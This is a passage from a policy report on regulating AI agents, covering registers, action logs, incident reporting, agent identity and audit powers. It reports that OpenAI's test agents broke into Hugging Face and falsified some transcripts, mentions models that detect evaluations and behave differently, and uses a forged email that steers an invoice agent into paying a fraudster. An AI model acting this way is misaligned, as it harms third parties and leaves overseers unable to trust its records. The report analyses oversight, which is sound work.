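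Most of the document directs officials and companies to study, develop or improve something, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as guidelines. It therefore looks like policy guidance and not a binding law, although it supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport. Later steps have added detail:

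- In June, China issued its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them digital identities, as reported by Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*.
- In August, a standards committee closed its consultation on a draft guide to security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation*.
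- In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-regulatory pact that covers trust, security and user protection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a July development on agents as part of a wider shift from broad principles towards more detailed, operational rules.

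Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents are overstated, because people can still set computing quotas, credit limits and access permissions, and can shut agents down. That view was easier to defend in May than after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The Chinese text also leaves others the difficult task of deciding which actions need the user's authorisation. For example, it does not specify whether changing a supplier's bank details does, and a firm that considered only the size of each action might well let its agent decide alone.

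## Disclosure: registers, action records and incident reports

Usually only the firm itself knows whether its agent can change a supplier's bank details alone. A law can make companies disclose such facts at three points:

- Registration comes before an agent acts. An authority learns who runs the agent and what it is supposed to do, and the services it visits may be able to look this up.
- Action records build up while the agent works. They show what it did and with which permissions, to whoever holds them and anyone entitled to ask.
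- Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. They tell an authority about one event, usually days later.

In the invoice case, a register might have contained the agent provider's name but nothing about the payment. A good action record would have shown the change of bank details to anyone who looked. No AI incident-reporting law in the EU, California or New York would have required anyone to report a €4,800 loss.

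### What developers publish by choice

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had published about 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be publicly available, need little setup and be able to do many kinds of task through other software. It also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a valuable or prominent developer. The sample has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

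The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. For the safety fields the share was 56% (135 of 240). In particular:

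- 25 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 3 had documented testing by a third party.
- 4 had a safety document about the agent itself, as opposed to the model underneath.
- 10 gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no monitoring of use beyond, at most, a notice that the user had reached a limit.

Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot had it in one.

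Someone may have run a test even if the field is blank, and business customers may receive documents that the public never sees. The sample also leaves out specialist agents and small developers, so it would exclude the agent that the twelve-person IT company built. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the first edition of the index, which covered 67 agents and in which fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations. The new figure for third-party testing is exactly 10%, but the two editions chose their agents so differently that the figures are weak evidence of a trend.

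Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The figures support the first point well, but they can't show which disclosures would have prevented harm.

### Senator Warner's register

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill concerns agents that shop, post or manage accounts for people on consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. His office's June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the details, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main components in the bill as introduced.

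A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, before its agent used a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. It would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, or an independent certification body could do so. The draft does not clearly require the agent to wait for the result, so an agent might operate for six months before anyone checked it.

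The agent would have duties that no contract or consent could waive:

- Loyalty. It must not benefit at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- Care. It must act as an ordinarily prudent person would.
- Data. It may use the user's data only to provide the service, and never for advertising or profiling.
- Records. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.
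- Delegation. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific authorisation, and the second agent then has the same duties.

The FTC could deregister a provider whose agents broke these duties and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

In return, platforms would have to give registered agents access on the same terms as the user, but could charge for heavy use and set security standards. A platform that turned an agent away on security grounds would have to explain why in a public report to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal.

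The bill's delegation rule would help most with the chain of three companies' agents, because the user would at least know that the other two agents existed. But the bill probably would not cover the invoice firm's chain, since business accounting software is not a consumer platform of that size.

Some of the drafting is odd. The duties fall on the agent, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft expressly attributes the agents' violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". If an agent made a single disastrous purchase, it might be hard to show that any company had broken the law. The draft also counts a person who runs an agent for themselves as a provider. Read literally, it would require a student to register with a federal agency before using OpenClaw through a shopping site's agent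 interface.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office justifies the register by citing "This Is Your Digital Life", an app that predates AI agents and collected Facebook users' data for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The developer had told Facebook that he was doing research, and a register based on self-attestation could have recorded the same claim. The FTC would then have had to find the problem in its later evaluation.

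In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) is sympathetic to the aim. Goodman thinks independent agents could help people avoid manipulative website designs and find better deals, and that the bill would stop platforms from supplying "double agents" that secretly serve the platform. But this requires an agent that can identify its user's interests and a user who can tell what the agent is doing. Goodman thinks these conditions do not yet exist, and that verifying an agent has stayed faithful to its user is a very hard technical problem.

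Access rules have had mixed results. The 1968 Carterfone decision let Americans attach their own devices to the telephone network, which Goodman says encouraged competition and innovation. The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly requires the largest platforms to open up, but it has been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. A badly made handset also posed little risk to the telephone network, while an agent that a stranger's message can redirect poses a real risk to a platform.

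Davis Wright Tremaine also raises that objection. Forced access could give attackers another way into a platform, and sellers might write product pages to steer agents rather than people. The bill also leaves open who pays when an authenticated agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive room than they expected, the register shows who supplied the agent but not who must pay for the error.

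Providers may also have little reason to register. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user, which is roughly how Comet works. Since the Ninth Circuit's August ruling in favour of Perplexity, that approach looks safer than it did when Warner wrote the bill.

Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced the bill, but the register would not have covered OpenAI's test agents because no consumer had delegated anything to them. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the attack. It would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment and create a voluntary incident-reporting system.

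### Reconstructing the invoice payment

Warner's draft requires records of an agent's actions without listing what each entry must contain. To reconstruct the invoice payment, an investigator would need at least five things about each tool call. For the change of bank details, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The firm's invoice agent, with its provider and the versions of its model and standing instructions |
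| Instruction | The bookkeeper's order to pay overdue invoices, and the email that announced a new account |
| Permission used | A token that lets the agent edit supplier details |
| Tool call | Replace the supplier's old account number with the new one |
| Result | The accounting software accepted the change at 09:04:11 |

Another entry would record the €4,800 payment one second later. Both entries would need the same task number, or nobody could tell that they were part of the same task.

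Ordinary accounting software probably keeps the last two fields already. They show a valid change followed by a valid payment, which looks the same whether the bookkeeper made a mistake, an employee stole the money or the agent acted on a forgery. The email distinguishes these explanations, so the instruction field has to include the outside text the model read as well as the user's order. The permission field shows that the firm could have prevented the loss by withholding one token. If the agent had used the bookkeeper's login, the identity field would be wrong.

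Srinivasan proposes a similar list for each handoff between agents: which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The list omits the permission and the outside service's reply. Without the reply, the record shows only what the agent tried to do.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

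The Act lists specific fields to log only for systems that identify people remotely. The fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the match. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A provider of a recruitment agent could hardly monitor it without logging its tool calls, so Article 12 probably requires most of the five fields in effect. But a provider could argue that logging scores and final rankings is enough, and no finished technical standard on logging resolves this yet.

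The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 12 would not apply to it. Where the logging duty does apply, it covers only the high-risk system, although much of what happened may be recorded in a tool supplier's logs. Logs need only be kept for six months, so a rejected applicant who learns a year later that the agent marked down career breaks may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence. Authorities can demand logs from the provider, but the applicant has a right only to an explanation of the decision and no general right under the Act to see the log.

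### Identifying an agent

A record is of limited use if the service an agent used cannot tell which agent it dealt with. Kolt describes proposals for agent IDs that users and auditors could look up, and for infrastructure that attributes each action to a particular agent and a particular person or organisation.

Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published both a stable name, which the agent's software sends with each web request, and the network addresses it uses. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A name alone proves little, because any program can send it. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to each request, which the website checks against a key that OpenAI has published. Another program cannot produce a valid signature without OpenAI's private key.

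The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but does not show whose instructions the agent was following or whether whoever gave them had authorised this step. To show that, a credential would also have to state who delegated the task, what the delegation covers and when it expires.

According to Srinivasan, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agent identity and authentication a core research priority of its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, and a NIST concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards to several agents working together. A separate project, OpenTelemetry, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls. Srinivasan thinks a law is still needed to make companies use them. Warner's bill would partly meet that need by directing NIST to identify or develop standards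 for agents' identity, delegation and auditable records.

Identifiers work best for companies that want to be identified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had no reason to sign their requests. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public learned that OpenAI was responsible only when OpenAI said so five days later. If well-behaved agents all signed their requests, a service could be more suspicious of unsigned automated traffic, but this would also penalise small developers who had not adopted signing.

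### Who must report an incident

The main AI laws require reports of different events at very different speeds.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
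| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incidents; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
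| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require actual harm. Two involve an injury or death, either after someone steals or tampers with a model or after a developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

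A California State Senate press release from the office of the senator who wrote the law gives major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of reportable incidents, but omits the condition that loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

### Whether these laws covered the July attack

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more cautious view in July. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply. They thought it was arguable whether there had been deception, because nobody knew if the agents had tried to hide what they did. They also accepted that the test was not designed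 to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish was the increase in catastrophic risk.

METR's report in late August found that agents had falsified some transcripts, which makes the deception easier to show. The last element, that the incident demonstrates a much greater risk of catastrophe, remains doubtful. Hundreds of agents organising themselves to break into another company might seem to meet it, but OpenAI could answer that the actual damage was small and that many improvements in capability raise the same risk. The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that one does not, it files nothing, and the state may never find out that there was a decision to check.

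According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such an assessment might have mentioned the attack later, but this requirement concerns overall risk and does not clearly oblige developers to describe any one event.

New York's law has the same definitions, so it would probably have given the same answer more quickly, except that it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems did not apply either, because OpenAI's agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market. (With the delay to the high-risk rules, that duty has practically nothing to apply to before December 2027.)

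The Act's duty for systemic-risk models is the one most likely to apply. Its definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, though the theft of data might count as a breach of fundamental-rights law. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model. The attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI probably had to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of that model's involvement. Whether OpenAI also had to report the unreleased model's involvement depends on whether the Act covers internal tests, which is disputed.

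UK law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. Data-protection law requires an organisation that suffers a personal-data breach to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That duty falls mainly on the organisation that was attacked, which may not know whose AI agent was responsible.

California's emergency office defends the narrow trigger by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for a law aimed at rare disasters. It fits less well with the purpose described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, the reporting requirement left out the most informative event of the law's first year. OpenAI published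 a detailed account anyway, but voluntary disclosure is patchy. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

California may widen the law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel appointed by the governor recommended in November that developers report more kinds of incident, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In July, the shorter deadline would have made no difference unless the law also covered more kinds of incident. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked in August for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security. Monitoring is valuable, but developers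 would still need a duty to report what they find to the state.

### Why a causal link is hard to prove

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a provider still investigating the cause could argue that the 15 days had not begun.

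The investigation can be slow for ordinary reasons. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects most applicants over 50. The cause might be the model, the recruiter's instructions, old interview notes in the agent's memory or the mix of applicants that month. The provider could change one of these and rerun the applications, but the same model can give different answers to the same input, so the provider would have to run each version many times. If an outside company's agent had scored the CVs first, the provider might be unable to rerun that step.

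Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws have this backwards, because a report is meant to produce information that a developer may not have at the start. They would base the duty to report an event, such as an unexpected behaviour or a security failure, on how much people can learn from it about risk. A trigger could be something a company can observe without having to explain its cause, such as an agent using a credential nobody had granted it or reaching a computer outside its test. Either trigger would have covered the July attack.

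### What disclosure costs

A full record of an agent's work would also include private information about its user. The invoice agent's log would contain the text of 40 emails, and the office agent's would contain the engineer's sick note. Warner's draft lets users tell an agent to delete its records, which protects them from their own provider but could also let a user whose agent had harmed someone else destroy the evidence. A better compromise might be to keep the tool calls and results for a fixed period, and to delete the full text the model read sooner unless someone reports a problem.

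Identifiers also create a privacy risk. If every request an agent made carried the same personal ID, shops and websites could combine records of the user's purchases, medical appointments and reading. A credential could instead name the agent's provider and include a code that only the provider can link to the user. A court could then identify the user through the provider, without the user's identity being revealed to every website.

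Trade secrets are a smaller problem when reports go to an authority than when they are made public. An agent's standing instructions may reveal how its provider built it, but an investigator can read them in confidence. Publishing security details is harder to defend. Warner's draft would make platforms' security standards for agents public, which would help honest developers meet them but also let attackers study them. Attackers also have a reason to steal logs that contain working passwords or tokens, so each entry should identify the credential without storing it.

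Reports can also pile up unread. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day in one country and one in 100,000 went wrong in a reportable way, the authority would receive 100 reports a day. At two hours each, reading them would occupy about 25 full-time staff. The reports would also lack detail. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary, and that some restrict whom the state can share its information with.

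One proposal is for companies to send a brief notice at first and a fuller account once they have dealt with the emergency, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. This would let officials spend their time on the few cases that need it. The agency would need staff who can recognise those cases and the power to ask further questions. At an August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

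## Audit: what an inspector may see and test

Disclosure mostly gives officials a company's own account of its AI systems. An audit lets an independent outsider check that account by examining the evidence behind it or testing the systems directly. What the auditor can find depends largely on what they are allowed to see.

### What each kind of access can show

Suppose the firm that lost €4,800 hires an auditor before it lets the invoice agent make payments again. The table ranks the kinds of access the auditor might get, starting with the least direct view of the agent's behaviour.

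| Access | What the auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the agent's instructions require approval before it changes bank details | Whether the agent follows them |
| Logs | That the agent changed the account at 09:04:11 and paid a second later | What it would do with a different forgery |
| Staff interviews | Who gave the agent its permissions, and whether anyone reads its alerts | Anything the staff do not know or will not admit |
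| The model alone | How often the model treats a stranger's email as an instruction | Whether the software around the model would stop the tool call |
| The working system, with its tools connected | How often a forged email leads to a payment | How the agent will behave after the firm changes it |

Documents describe what a company intended, which may differ from what happened. Anthropic first released models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which took the figures from Anthropic's risk report. An auditor would have found this gap by comparing the number of exchanges with the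 number that passed through a filter, but not by reading the safety policy alone.

An auditor can use accurate logs to establish what an agent did at a particular time. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their transcripts, so an auditor should compare an agent's log with a record the agent cannot edit, such as the accounting software's change history.

Inspectors can use interviews to understand decisions that leave few records, such as the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that METR interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims about an earlier risk report.

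Testing the model alone can show whether it tends to obey instructions hidden in emails, but some tendencies are hard to find by questioning it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

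The auditor could test the working system by connecting a copy of the agent, with the same permissions, to a copy of the accounting software and a dummy bank, then sending it 300 forged emails. If none led to a payment, the auditor could be 95% confident that the agent's true failure rate for such emails was below about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass 300 independent trials only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). But a real fraudster would write different emails, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently. The dummy bank must also have no connection to real systems, and the auditor should check this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both mistakenly believed that their cybersecurity tests were sealed.

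Even a perfect test would not show who authorised a particular payment in March. The auditor would still need logs and interviews for that.

### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

The Commission's AI Office can now demand most of this access from some companies. The 2026 amendments gave it new powers over AI systems, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). They would not normally cover the invoice agent, because another company made its model. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), arranges the powers as follows:

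- Article 75 sets out which systems the AI Office supervises. A national authority can ask it to look into a suspected breach by one of their providers, and it must say within four months whether it will act.
- Article 75a covers investigations, including information requests and inspections.
- Article 75b lets the AI Office make a company's promises to comply legally binding. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change materially or if the company gave it false or incomplete information.
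- Article 75c covers findings of non-compliance, fines and daily penalties.
- Article 75d protects the company's rights of defence, including access to the AI Office's file, and requires the AI Office to publish its decisions.

Information requests take two forms. A company does not have to answer a "simple request", but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A request made by formal decision is binding. Both can cover technical documents and information about the supply chain. For high-risk systems, they can also cover training data and, if other checks have not been enough, source code. Since a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request, a cautious one may not answer, and the AI Office will probably need formal decisions for anything contentious.

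Officials can also inspect a company remotely or on site. They can enter its business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. The power to enter premises does not cover a laboratory in San Francisco, so the AI Office would depend on documents and remote inspection for many American developers.

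The most useful power for inspecting agents may be in Article 75a(6), which lets the AI Office order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. This seems broad enough to cover testing a working agent, although the article does not specify whether the company must supply realistic copies of the connected tools. The AI Office can also order a company to keep relevant data, which would stop it from deleting logs after the usual six months. It can appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

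A company that defies a binding request or an inspection order can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for misleading answers are €7.5 million and 1%. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day.

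Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reports that the member states' first compromise required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, while their second only allowed it to. The final text follows the second, so the AI Office may decline to investigate. It also keeps the second compromise's rule that companies need not answer simple requests.

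The AI Office has these powers to enforce the Act, so their value depends on the duties it can enforce. Suppose the same provider made the invoice agent and its underlying model, and the AI Office found that the agent paid one in ten forged invoices. The agent is probably not high-risk, and the Act does not generally require such an agent to resist forgeries. The AI Office could document the weakness but might have no breach to punish.

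### Testing the model underneath

The powers to inspect general-purpose models come from Articles 91 and 92 of the original Act, which the 2026 amendments did not change. These powers also became applicable on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board that represents the member states. It can do so if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide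 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An evaluator could connect the model to a fake mailbox and a fake bank to see how it tends to behave as an agent, but this would not show whether the invoice agent's own safeguards would stop a bad tool call. Neither article lets the AI Office enter the provider's offices or question its staff, so its inspection powers are stronger over a system than over the model inside it. Where one company makes both, inspecting the system might also produce evidence about the model, because the AI Office may use what it collects for any purpose of the Act.

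### A tool supplier's records

The accounting software's history is probably the best independent record of the fraudulent payment, but neither the AI Office nor a national AI authority clearly has the power to demand it from the software's maker. The inspection powers in Article 75a apply to an "operator", which the Act defines as a provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. A company that only supplies a tool is none of these. Articles 91 and 92 apply only to providers of general-purpose models.

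An authority could get some of the records indirectly. It could ask the agent's provider for its logs, which should contain the accounting software's replies. A national authority could ask the deploying firm to export the history from its own account. If the agent were high-risk, the written agreement under Article 25(4) could give the provider technical access to the tool, and the authority could then ask the provider what it had learned. But none of these would reveal what only the supplier knows, such as that the fraudster's account number had appeared in 30 other customers' records that week.

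The final amendments make breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to fines. However, the new provision in the Council of the EU's text refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", so it is doubtful whether an authority could fine an ordinary tool supplier for refusing to sign an agreement. Other laws may partly fill the gap. For instance, if the records contain personal data, a data-protection authority can demand information from a company that processes that data on a customer's behalf.

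### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois and California

Illinois and California have turned to private auditors. In July 2026 Illinois began requiring large developers of frontier AI to have an independent audit every year, which earlier laws in California and New York did not require (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the law's thresholds and penalties. In September California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a class of private assessors, called independent verification organisations, that the state will vet (text reproduced in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

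| | Illinois | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Nobody, because the scheme is voluntary |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company that wants an assessment |
| Who pays | The developer | The company may pay market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result |
| When it starts | Audits from 1 January 2028 | State criteria for assessors due by 1 January 2028 |
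| Who can impose consequences | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The state can suspend or end an assessor's designation |

In both states the company picks its own auditor. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. California's criteria address part of this problem by requiring the state to consider whether an assessor manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the company's control. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

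The public may learn little from the results. California's assessors must report each year to a state agency and the Legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they need not include their findings about any company. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a bad audit is unlikely to lead to a penalty unless that office learns of it.

An audit can also consist mostly of paperwork. Illinois requires an audit of compliance, and an auditor might confirm that a developer has adopted the right policies without running an agent. SB 813 shifted toward this kind of audit during drafting. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version defines it as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state must still consider whether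 an assessor can judge the risks of a system in operation, so audits could still include proper testing.

Legislators also removed a strong incentive to take part. SB 813 at first gave developers of certified models a defence against injury claims, which a later version replaced with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case. Fewer developers will probably volunteer as a result, but developers also have less reason to look for a lenient assessor.

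*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticises a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic, partly because it would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Payment seems a smaller problem than the power to choose and replace the evaluator. The amended AI Act separates the two for some high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to an approved testing body, and the provider pays that body directly. The Commission can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly.

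### What Anthropic's withheld examples changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can gain from evidence the public does not see. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from very low to low. METR published a review of that part of the report on 20 October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

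Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the published report would probably have overestimated the monitoring, which is good evidence for giving auditors more than published documents. METR still agreed with the overall rating, so the withheld examples affected its view of one safeguard more than its overall conclusion.

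For a review in March, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft internal review and five passages that it had removed from the public version of an earlier report (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also lists some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR had no legal power to demand more, so it depended on what Anthropic agreed to share. A less candid company could have picked milder examples.

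More access does not always change an inspector's conclusions. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Trade secrets, private data and security

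A statement like that also reasonably addresses companies' fears about trade secrets, because the auditor reads the confidential evidence and tells the public whether it affected the conclusions. California's SB 813 similarly lets assessors remove trade secrets and security details from their annual reports, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

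The EU's AI Office can use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. This protects companies, but it also seems to prevent the Office from giving the invoice firm a log that would support the firm's claim for €4,800.

Users' privacy is hard to protect during an audit because an agent's logs contain their emails. Rao and colleagues report that companies may be unable to share such logs lawfully without consent, and that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help identify a user even without a name. A test with invented invoices is therefore better than reading real mailboxes when it would answer the auditor's question.

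An audit can create security risks. A credential that lets an auditor run a payment agent would attract thieves, and a list of the scam emails that worked on the agent would help fraudsters. The auditor could use a credential that reaches only dummy accounts and expires after the test, and could delay publishing the emails until the provider has fixed the fault. Access to a model's internal workings carries more risk, because a thief who copied the model could run it without the developer's safeguards. To reduce that risk, the auditor could examine the model on the developer's computers. That would make the audit slower and give the developer more control over it, but it seems justified for the most capable models.

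### Between one audit and the next

An agent's model, tools and permissions can all change after an audit, so the audit report should list the ones the auditor tested. A rule could require a new test only when the provider replaces the model, or when the agent gains the power to spend money, delete records or grant access. If every change made the audit invalid, a firm that added a tool each week would need a new audit each week.

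Behaviour can also change without any such event, so someone has to keep watching. Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the US standards institute NIST after three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. They explain that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. They divide monitoring after release into six categories:

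- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- whether it complies with the law
- what large-scale effects it has

For the invoice agent, a security monitor might raise an alarm whenever a payment follows a change of bank details within a day.

The report identifies many more problems than solutions. Workshop participants complained that there were no agreed standards for monitoring, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that nobody knew what to do when monitoring turned up something odd. Rao and colleagues leave questions open, including who should do the monitoring and how often.

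Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene when necessary. That seems right for agents whose tools change every week. But if every agent sent a live feed to a public authority, officials could read many private mailboxes. It would be less intrusive for companies to monitor the agents and for auditors to test that monitoring.

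For example, an auditor could send the invoice agent 20 forged emails at unannounced times over a year, each giving the number of an account the auditor controls, and would return any money the firm paid. The auditor would count how many emails the monitor flagged and time the staff's response. If the monitor flagged 15, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Twenty emails would be enough to expose a very poor monitor, but showing that a monitor was reliable would take many more.

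The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, under a plan that each provider writes. The final amendments require the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The second compromise would have made the guidance due on 2 December 2027, the day those duties begin. The invoice agent's provider would probably not have to write such a plan.

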